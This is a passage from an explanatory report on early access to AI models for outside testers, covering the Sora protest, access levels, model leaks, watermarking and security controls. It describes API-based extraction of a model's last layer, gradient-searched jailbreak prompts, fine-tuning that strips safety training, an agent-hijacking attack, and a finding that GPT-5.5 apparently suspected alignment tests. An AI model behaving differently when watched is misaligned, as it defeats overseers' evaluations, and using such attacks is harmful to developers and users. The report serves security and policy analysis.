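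Even this would not prevent all sharing. An artist could take requests from strangers by email, type them into the official page and send back the videos. But the visitors made a video about every 50 seconds for three hours, and few people would keep that up by hand. A more skilled protester could write software to operate the official page on the registered computer, but that would take more work, and the protester's own machine would have to handle the traffic.

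Usage caps would have limited the damage without preventing it. The letter described the artists' access as unlimited, although the long queue suggests that something was already restricting how many videos the page could make at once. The figures in the system card average about 1,700 requests per tester over nine months, or roughly six a day. A cap of 50 a day would have been far more than the average artist needed, and would have stopped a page running on one token after 50 videos instead of 217. But if twenty protesters had pooled their tokens, the same cap would have allowed 1,000.

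A low daily cap would also hinder honest work, because artists don't spread their requests evenly. TechCrunch mentions that the filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips with an early version of Sora to get a usable one. A better approach would be to give each artist a monthly allowance and limit how many videos an account can make at the same time. An artist working alone seldom needs ten at once, but a public page does. Artists could ask for a temporary increase before a deadline.

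Marks on the videos did not stop the page. Most of the clips that TechCrunch saw carried OpenAI's visible watermark, which showed where a clip came from but not whose token was used to make it. Visible marks also spoil work intended for a cinema or gallery. After artists complained, OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one. It kept C2PA data in the files, a standard record of where a file came from, but people can make a copy without that record, for instance by filming the screen.

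A copy-specific watermark, a hidden mark that differs between recipients, could in principle link a clip to one artist's account. It would be most useful if clips from an unreleased model appeared anonymously online and the developer had no other clue. In this case OpenAI could find the page, and its own logs would presumably show which tokens the page was using. Several of the protesters also signed the letter during the day. OpenAI would have learned little from a watermark that it could not find out faster by other means, and the risk of being traced does not deter people who intend to sign their names.

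### What could have removed the motive

The remaining remedies would not have stopped artists from building the page, but might have made them less inclined to. The simplest is to pay them. Giving each of 300 artists $1,500, about the size of a competition prize, would have cost $450,000, or 0.0003 per cent of the $150 billion valuation that the protesters cited. OpenAI has since said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, so it accepts the principle of paying another kind of tester. Some artists might regard free access as enough payment, since, according to Domus, Sora came at launch with a ChatGPT subscription costing $200 a month.

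Payment could also make the publicity problem worse, since audiences may trust a paid artist's praise less. The developer should pay for time spent testing, whatever the artist says about the product, and disclose the payment. That would address the complaint in the letter about unpaid labour, but probably not all of Elwes's objections, which were also about who builds these systems and whose interests they serve.

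Letting artists criticise it would have cost OpenAI less money and addressed a more specific grievance. The terms could have let artists give their opinions of Sora and the programme at any time, while keeping launch dates and technical details confidential. OpenAI could also have published a short list of content forbidden in videos and promised to check submissions within, say, two working days. Artists would then have known that OpenAI rejected a video because of its content, not because of their attitude to the company.

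Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* argues that people with early access should hold their criticism until the product is public, when others can judge it too. This convention is sensible for product reviews but fits badly with a programme meant to improve the product. The protesters wanted to change Sora's development before its release, so criticism after release would have come too late. A developer can ask artists to keep a bug private until engineers have fixed it and still let them speak publicly about their pay.

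The artists could already complain to OpenAI's staff through Slack, the messaging service on which the programme ran. Elwes reports having openly discussed the system's effect on artists, and having told OpenAI early on about wanting to engage critically with it. This is only Elwes's account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI had heard the criticism and had not changed enough to satisfy the critics. To be useful, a complaints channel needs someone with the authority to change the terms and a date by which that person must answer. Participants who remain unhappy should be able to leave publicly without breaking their agreement, because a resignation letter does much less damage than a proxy page.

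All these measures would have made a protest less likely, and they are worth having for the artists' sake, but none is reliable as security. If OpenAI had satisfied nineteen of the twenty protesters, the last would still have had a working token, though someone acting alone might have been less willing to use it. Tying credentials to an approved application would have blocked this particular page regardless of how the artists felt.

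### Later programmes

Google took a more restrictive approach when it previewed its video model Veo 2 in December 2024. People joined a waiting list to use it on Google's experimental site VideoFX, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of ‘art washing’* (2024). Google capped clips at eight seconds and 720p, although the model could produce two minutes at up to 4K. A stolen or shared login would have given strangers only this reduced version. The limits did not by themselves stop people sharing logins, and they made the preview less useful to professional filmmakers.

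OpenAI took a different approach with its Sora app in 2025, requiring new users to have an invitation code from an existing user, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. This gave users a permitted way to share the app. If each invited friend opens a separate account, the developer can also suspend that friend without suspending the person who invited them. But the developer no longer chooses its users, and the app quickly became one of the most popular downloads in Apple's store. Such invitations may suit the launch of a consumer product with working filters, but they would be a poor way to choose testers for a model that still needs to be kept from the public.

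## How much access to give: API, deeper access or weights

The artists who tested Sora needed only a page with a prompt box. Testers who judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous may need a version without safeguards, a view of its reasoning, or a way to examine its internal computations. Each of these also gives more access to a dishonest tester, or to anyone who steals an honest tester's credential.

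### Six levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester sends prompts through an API to the version the developer plans to release and reads its answers. The results apply directly to what customers will use, but the tester can learn little about the model's knowledge from a refusal.

At the next level, testers use the API to reach a version with reduced safeguards. It helps if they can switch off each safeguard separately. If a request for a nerve agent recipe fails with the filters on and succeeds with them off, the filters stopped it. If it fails both times, the model either refused or couldn't answer, and a helpful-only version can show which. Charnock and colleagues still count this as shallow access, because testers see only inputs and outputs. But it probably adds more misuse risk than any other step short of handing over the weights.

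A developer can also provide more information about each answer, such as the model's reasoning traces (the record of its chain of thought), which can change how a result is interpreted. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn something. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52 per cent of these tests Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the traces that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended). Apollo found no such signs in comparison tests. The model may therefore have answered correctly because it suspected it was being tested.

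Log-probabilities, the scores for each possible next word, mainly save time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who estimates that rate by counting needs about 100,000 attempts to get within 10 per cent, because the relative error for a rate *p* over *n* attempts is about √((1 − *p*)/(*pn*)). If the API returns log-probabilities for text she supplies, she can add them up and calculate the rate from one request. This works only for the exact wording she checks, and a model can express the same dangerous content in thousands of ways.

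Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The tester uploads the examples, the developer's servers train a separate copy, and the tester queries that copy without receiving its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that safety training only suppressed. A developer who allows unrestricted fine-tuning withholds very little by refusing to supply a helpful-only version, because the tester can make one.

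Inspection lets testers see a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it handles a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output). They may also be able to change the activations and see the effect. They can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their analysis and returns the results. They can use this access to look for internal signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, for example.

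Someone who has the weights can do all of this without anyone's permission, and this is the only level of access that the developer can't withdraw, as the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu showed. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares access through an interface to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What it exposes | Can the developer withdraw it? |
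|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | How the planned product behaves and whether its safeguards work | Unreleased abilities; answers that a rival could use to train a copy | Yes, though the tester may keep saved answers |
| API to a reduced-safeguard version | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Direct help with serious crimes | Yes, but not instructions the model has already given |
| Reasoning traces and log-probabilities | How the model reached an answer; how likely rare answers are | Better material for copying; clues to the model's size and design | Yes, except for what the tester has recorded |
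| Fine-tuning through an API | Abilities that safety training hid; how easily safeguards come off | A way to make a reduced-safeguard version | Yes, if the developer also shuts off the tuned copies |
| Inspection of internals | Hidden flaws that prompts may miss; signs of deliberate underperformance | Design secrets and, with a badly built interface, possibly weights | Yes for future sessions, but not for what the tester has learned |
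| Weights | Anything the tester has the skill and hardware to investigate | The whole model | No |

Researchers usually classify access as "black-box" (prompts and answers only), "grey-box" (some view of the internals) or "white-box" (full view). Charnock and colleagues used these categories to define three access levels for dangerous-capability evaluations, and specified the documents that should accompany each. Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access, including helpful-only versions and the chain of thought, and suits minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses, for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 adds activations, gradients and full internal test reports, for when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

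These labels are too loose to put in a contract, so it is safer to list each permission. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a tester's own examples as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as requiring something close to white-box access. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels but move the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. They also include the weights in AL3, although Charnock and colleagues describe ways to provide that level of access without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Two people could therefore agree on "AL3" while one expects a supervised terminal and the other expects a copy of the weights.

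Charnock and colleagues say developers could clearly offer AL2 today because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. That is hard to reconcile with their warning that grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than black-box access, including leaks of methods for getting past safeguards. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as high risk for tampering, for bypassing safeguards and for misuse. If the developer trains a separate copy for each tester, testers cannot tamper with the version customers will use, but they could still bypass safeguards or misuse their copy. So AL2 is feasible for testers the developer would already trust with a helpful-only model, but giving it to anyone else is much riskier.

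### Is questioning the model enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that testing a model through prompts and answers can reveal a fault but provides poor evidence that a fault is absent. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend on which ones they think of. They may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, unless they happen to type the trigger. The model's own explanations are not a reliable substitute, because they may not match the computation behind its answers.

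Gradients make the search for faults more efficient than guesswork. To get past a refusal, a tester can run a program that uses gradients to find which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, makes one of those changes and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a program on openly available models and then trying the prompts on the closed ones. These attacks show that the method is powerful, but they also slightly weaken the case for giving outside testers gradients, since testers can develop attacks on open models in the same way.

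Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With prompts alone, she can only collect answers and look for bias, but access to activations would let her train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. That would be stronger evidence than a series of even-handed answers, although a classifier can also fail because it was trained on the wrong activations.

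*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box testing, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box testing works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and measures how the system behaves in practice. Some serious faults also lie outside the model. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. These were ordinary software flaws, and gradients would have been little help in finding them. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI's team could take control of the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

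Under what Shevlane calls "structured access", people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do and prevents them from removing the limits. This gives developers options between offering only a prompt box and releasing the weights. Shevlane argues that withholding part of the software works less well, citing Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This made the chatbot unusable for most people but left it fully usable by anyone who found substitute code online. An interface allows finer distinctions, such as letting academics run tests on a model's internals while keeping the weights private. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than paying customers.

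*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on published studies and interviews with AI researchers to work out what such an interface should offer. It concludes that prompting a model, preferably after fine-tuning it, is enough for many current evaluations, but that research into how models work often requires inspecting and changing their internals. Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API that offers fine-tuning, the model's raw scores, and related models of different sizes. The API should also keep each version available after newer ones appear, so that researchers can repeat experiments. Their guiding principle is to give researchers the least access their work requires.

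Casper and colleagues disagree with this less than their paper's title suggests, since they also think developers can keep the weights on their own servers. They describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. In one proposed version, the auditor develops her analysis on a mock model and then submits it to run on the real one. The difficulty is deciding which results may leave the server. Releasing a few weights may be harmless, but releasing the products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct many more. They therefore propose a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

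Until someone builds such an interface, a developer can invite auditors to its premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. A visitor who works on the developer's computer, without a phone or an internet connection, can examine almost anything while taking away very little. But on-site visits are slow and expensive, and testers may not be able to use their own tools.

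Casper and colleagues are right about the limits of prompts, but there is little evidence that inspecting a model's internals would improve evaluations of unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been most useful on open models and that outside evaluators had not tried them on closed ones by January 2026. Nobody can show what these methods would find in a closed model until a developer allows their use. A sensible trial would bring one team to the developer's premises to answer one question, such as whether a model is hiding an ability. For most other tests, a developer can ask which analysis a tester plans to run and grant only the access it requires. For example, a biologist judging a model's laboratory advice needs a helpful-only version of the model but not its gradients.

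### How an API can reveal part of a model

API access can reveal some information about a model's weights even when the weights stay on a server. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of several commercial models through their ordinary APIs.

Before a language model chooses its next token, it computes *h* internal numbers. Its last layer multiplies these by a fixed grid of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and *h* is 1,024, each prompt produces a list of 50,000 scores, but these lists can vary in only 1,024 independent ways because each is calculated from 1,024 numbers. The researchers collected lists from many prompts. After enough prompts, every new list was a combination of earlier ones, so they found *h* by counting the independent lists. The same calculation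 gave them the grid of weights, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

The APIs returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but a setting called logit bias let users raise the score of any token. The researchers raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until those tokens appeared among the most likely, recorded their log-probabilities, corrected for the increase and moved on to the next few.

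For less than $20, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found *h* for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The researchers proposed defences including refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, and adding random noise to the scores.

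The attack did not produce a working copy of the model, since a model has many other layers. It still matters for early access because evaluators ask for the same scores that the attack used. A developer that gives a tester log-probabilities can turn off logit bias for that account unless the tester needs it. The activations entering the last layer form a list of length *h*, so a tester who can read them learns *h* immediately. A developer that wants to keep its model's dimensions secret therefore can't offer these activations in raw form.

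### Copying a model by training on its outputs

Distillation needs only the model's answers, not scores. The copier chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants, discards bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. The copy has different weights and may be much smaller. It imitates the original best on the kinds of task the prompts covered, and may do badly on others. Reasoning traces make better training material than short answers because the copy can learn the intermediate steps.

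Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and they measure how much material the companies collected, not how much ability they copied.

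The average was about 670 exchanges per account. An honest evaluator running an automated test could send that many in an afternoon, so a high volume of requests is weak evidence of copying. The content of the requests is better evidence, because an evaluator usually repeats a fixed set of tasks under different conditions, while someone copying the model wants wide coverage and has little reason to ask the same thing twice.

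Vetting makes it hard to exploit an early-access programme with thousands of fake accounts, but a single dishonest tester could still collect a useful set of answers. If the model is due for release in a few weeks, the tester gains only a few weeks' head start. The loss is greater with a helpful-only version, or a model the developer never plans to release publicly, because a rival can't wait and collect the same answers later.

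Hurel and colleagues rate theft of a model through ordinary queries as a medium risk. Their suggested controls include an endpoint limited to the agreed evaluation, reviews of query patterns, and contracts that forbid collecting answers for distillation. Testers need transcripts to support their findings, so the contract should not ban keeping answers altogether. It can instead specify where testers store the transcripts and when they must delete them.

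### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware, could protect both the developer's weights and the testers' questions. It keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

The developer and the tester first agree on a program that will run the evaluation. The hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and both sides check it. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights and the tester her encrypted questions. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed, such as a score, so the tester never receives the weights and the developer never sees the questions. This protects the tester better than zero data retention, which depends on the developer keeping a promise.

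OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. The trial was a small demonstration, far short of a full evaluation of an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues, citing OpenMined's work, note one practical limit, which is that all parties have to be online at the same time. They add that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. In May 2024 OpenAI said it was exploring confidential computing for graphics processors (the chips that run large models), which takes the same general approach.

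Even an efficient enclave would suit some evaluations better than others. An enclave that released only a score would have hidden the shortcuts that METR's reviewers found in GPT-5.4's work. If it released full transcripts, testers could do their job but could also use the answers for distillation. Tests in which a model uses the internet are even harder to run in an enclave, because data has to leave it during the test.

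Both sides also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Researchers have sometimes extracted secrets from processors designed to protect them by measuring the processors' timing or power use. And the tester needs evidence that the weights in the enclave are the ones the developer will release. The program could compute a fingerprint of the weights, but someone independent would have to compare it with the released version.

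Enclaves therefore look most useful for secret question sets that a program can mark. A government could test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, for instance, without showing its classified questions to the company.

### What the EU Code asks for

AI developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, those subject to the Act's rules on "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

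Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. A company is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access requirement, which is that evaluators must have adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities), chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

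According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also says evaluation teams should receive training data and past test results where these suit the risk and the method. After release, companies must continue to give outside evaluators the chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A company that plans to delete its helpful-only version at launch would therefore have to keep and protect it for longer.

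The Code does not settle how deep the access must go. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1, which is black-box access, meets the minimum. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently, and there are good reasons to. The Code's list of examples includes activations and gradients, which black-box testers never see. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues themselves treat AL2, which includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities, as the state of the art. A company that offers only black-box access should therefore expect to explain why that is enough. It could argue that the Code gives activations and gradients only as examples, and that the access needed depends on the risk and the method.

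The security requirement could also limit who does the testing. A university group may have the best biologists but no staff to run a secure computer system. If a company sets security conditions that only two or three organisations can meet, and those are busy, it could claim the exemption for failing to find an evaluator. Regulators could check such a claim by asking which organisations the company approached, what security it demanded and whether it offered to provide a secure system.

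## Handing over weights: LLaMA and Miqu

Meta and Mistral let approved outsiders run LLaMA and Miqu on their own machines, and both models ended up on the open internet.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta said that few researchers could get full access to such models, which made it harder to study problems such as bias and misinformation. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply, and Meta promised to decide case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

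On 3 March someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a BitTorrent download of the whole LLaMA family. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. If the match was exact, Meta had probably sent every researcher the same file, so nobody could tell from the leaked copy whose it was. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, blamed an unknown person with approved access in its newsletter. That is the most likely explanation, but Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

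Meta said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that its way of releasing the model still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution disagreed, telling CyberScoop in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was now in the worst position of all, because every malicious user could get it while most of the public still couldn't.

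In June two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the leak predictable and Meta's protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what had stopped them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting people run the model in a restricted environment run by Meta. Any developer should be able to answer these questions before handing over weights.

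The senators' other complaint was that LLaMA had few safeguards. ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. Better vetting would not have changed this, because approved researchers had the same model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, built a chatbot from LLaMA and other people prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

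### How long it takes to copy a model

The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the model is 130 gigabytes, or 1,040 gigabits at 8 bits per byte. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can move it in 1,040 seconds, or about 17 minutes. All four LLaMA models together have 118 billion parameters and would take about 31 minutes.

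Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest model takes up about 33 GB and transfers in a little over 4 minutes. An administrator who checked network traffic once an hour could miss the transfer.

The most capable models are larger. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, puts their size in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Transferring 2 terabytes at the same speed would take almost four and a half hours, which gives a defender more time to notice. But an insider with physical access could carry that much away on a portable drive.

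A leaker doesn't need a fast connection either. BitTorrent cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on to others, so the first person has to upload only about one full copy. At 50 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection, uploading the 130 GB file would take just under six hours.

### What takedown requests can achieve

Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face. Meta responded with takedown requests. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta alleged that a GitHub repository called llama-dl hosted the model or helped people to download it. Other users had copied the repository, and after reviewing a sample of the copies, Meta alleged that most of them infringed its rights too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Clement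 Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users against uploading the weights.

One letter to GitHub could thus remove hundreds of pages, but no equivalent company runs BitTorrent. Its files are stored in pieces on the computers of people who have downloaded them, who are in many countries and often anonymous. Meta sent the notice 17 days after the leak, so anyone who wanted the weights had had plenty of time to save a copy on their own machine, which a notice to a website could not remove. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions one user who ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100. That chip has at most 80 GB of memory, so the user had presumably compressed the model to fit.

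Takedown requests still have some value because they make the model harder for casual users to find, discourage established companies from building on it and show a court that the owner never consented. Meta's notice relied on copyright, however, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a training program has calculated. The requests also affect people unequally because, as *Runaway LLaMA* points out, conscientious researchers will respect Meta's rights while bad actors use the leaked copy.

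### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan. The model came close to GPT-4 on one test, which was unusual for a model that anyone could download. VentureBeat reported that it used Mistral's prompt format and that one machine-learning scientist wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

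Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to mark models, says the employee published it inadvertently. That seems unlikely, since the uploader used a pseudonym and included instructions for prompting the model.

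Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", and did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. This was a reasonable response to a leak he could no longer undo, since Mistral had newer models and its reputation depended partly on the open-source developers who were enjoying this one. But the leak probably did the company some harm. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu did better in some tests than Mistral Medium, which Mistral was then selling through its API.

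The compression slightly limited what the employee could leak. Users soon converted Miqu back to a 16-bit format, which made it easier to train further, but the conversion could not restore the precision that Mistral had removed. If a program rounds 0.1234 to 0.12, writing the result to four decimal places gives 0.1200. A developer that must hand over weights can therefore send a quantised copy and keep the original, unless the tester needs to study the exact model that customers will use.

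### How copy-specific watermarks work

After the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety suggested borrowing a method from the film industry. Studios put watermarks on the "screener" copies that they send to critics before a film's release, so that they can trace a pirated copy to the critic who received it. A developer can do the same with weights by putting a copy-specific watermark in each file. A common watermark, identical in every copy, can prove only that the model came from the developer. (Text watermarks have another purpose. They mark what a model writes, so that people can recognise the writing later.)

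Mensch did not say which kind of watermark Miqu carried, or that the watermark had identified the leaker. He knew that the leaker worked for a customer, but he could have learned this without the watermark. The customer may have admitted the leak, or Mistral may have given that version to only one company.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a watermark that is different in each copy of a model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

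To mark the copies, the developer assigns each recipient a codeword. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a codeword has eight digits, each from 0 to 5. For every possible digit at every position, the developer trains a small set of changes to the weights, 48 sets in all. Each set makes the router choose particular experts when a prompt begins with a secret string of characters, and is meant to have no effect on ordinary prompts. These sets cover 6^8, or about 1.7 million, codewords, so the developer doesn't need to train a new model for each recipient.

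Distribution is then quick. The developer takes the eight sets that spell the recipient's codeword, adds them to the weights, records who is getting the copy and sends it. The developer must keep the unmarked model secret, because someone who had both versions could subtract one from the other to find the mark.

If a suspicious model turns up, the developer can detect the mark by running the model with each secret string and checking which experts the router chooses. If the developer can only send prompts to a website that it suspects of running the model, it can look for the small changes that the routing causes in next-token probabilities, provided the site reveals them. A statistical comparison with the unmarked model helps to avoid false positives.

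In the last step, attribution, the developer reads the codeword and looks up the recipient. Liu and colleagues report that they identified the right recipient with PPMoE up to 100 per cent of the time when they could inspect the weights, and at least 98.8 per cent of the time from output probabilities alone.

Even a perfectly read codeword identifies only which copy leaked. If 200 employees use one company's server, the codeword identifies the company's copy, and its managers still have to find the person responsible. If a thief steals the file from an honest tester, the codeword identifies that tester's copy. A developer should treat a match as a reason to investigate and shouldn't assume that the recipient broke the agreement.

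### How long the mark must be

With *b* bits, a developer can make 2^*b* different marks. Ten recipients need at least 4 bits, because 3 bits give only 8 marks. A thousand recipients need 10 bits, which give 1,024.

These minimums leave no room for reading errors. If 1,000 of the 1,024 possible marks are assigned, a single misread bit will almost always point to an innocent recipient. With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion possible marks, so a random reading has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching any of the 1,000 recipients. The developer can also space the assigned marks far enough apart that a reading with two or three wrong bits is still closest to the right one.

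Recipients may also work together. Two of them could compare their copies to find where the weights differ, or average the copies so that each person's mark is only half as strong. Liu and colleagues use a Tardos code, which is designed so that a mixture of several people's codewords can still be traced to at least one of them. This works only for groups up to a size that the developer chooses in advance, and the required code length grows roughly with the square of that size. Planning for ten colluders instead of two would require a code about 25 times as long.

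### Whether marks survive changes to the model

People who run a leaked model may damage its mark without meaning to. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) lists changes that users commonly make, including quantisation, fine-tuning and pruning, which sets less important weights to zero. A mark that shifts a weight by 0.001 can disappear if quantisation rounds that weight to the nearest 0.01. Marks that alter the model's behaviour through many weights are more likely to survive, but fine-tuning can overwrite that behaviour. Merging, in which a user averages the weights of two related models, weakens a mark that only one of them contains.

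*EverTracer* (2025) tests a mark against some of these changes. It trains the model to memorise certain texts, then examines the probabilities that a suspect model gives them. The paper reports that the mark was robust in tests that included pruning and merging, but acknowledges that it tried only a limited range of both. It leaves MEraser, a method for erasing such marks, to future work. Detection requires token-level log-probabilities, which someone running a stolen model has no reason to provide. Detection is also meant to prove ownership, so even a successful result would not have shown Mistral which customer the leak came from.

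Liu and colleagues report that PPMoE withstands various attempts to remove it, with almost no loss in the model's performance. They assume that the attacker can't afford large-scale distillation. A distilled copy might not carry the mark, and Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies suggest that some rivals can pay for millions of exchanges. The method also depends on a router, which neither LLaMA nor Llama 2 had.

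The designers of each mark also tested it, so the results probably show it at its best. A trial would be more convincing if an independent team were paid to remove the marks from copies of the model without ruining it. Until then, a developer can reasonably use copy-specific marks to deter and investigate leaks, but the expectation of tracing a leak shouldn't persuade it to hand over weights it would otherwise withhold.

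The developer can try to deter leaks with little effort by telling every recipient that the copies are individually marked, while keeping the secret strings to itself. This might dissuade an enthusiastic employee with a job to lose, but probably not someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

### Controls at a tester's site

RAND's report sets out five security levels for weights, based on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below it and includes all the lower levels' controls. RAND also considered on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model, so the levels can be applied to a tester's site.

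| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login (a password plus a second proof of identity); limits on shared accounts; a record of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; a guarded data centre; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
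| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; no other devices nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; strict limits on suppliers |

SL3 is the first level to account for insiders. RAND warns that SL2 does not, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A customer could therefore have met every SL2 requirement and still been unprepared for the employee who leaked Miqu. SL3 would have conflicted with the purpose of the LLaMA release, because it requires authorised users to work through an interface designed to prevent copying, and Meta wanted researchers to download the weights and experiment freely.

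RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict.

The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the system. A server restricted by hardware to 1 megabit per second can still send about 125,000 characters of text every second, enough for many people to use the model at once. Copying 130 GB of weights at that speed would take 12 days, and a quantised copy would take three. The limit would also hinder a tester who needed to export large files of activations, which may be why some experts warned of severe harm to legitimate use.

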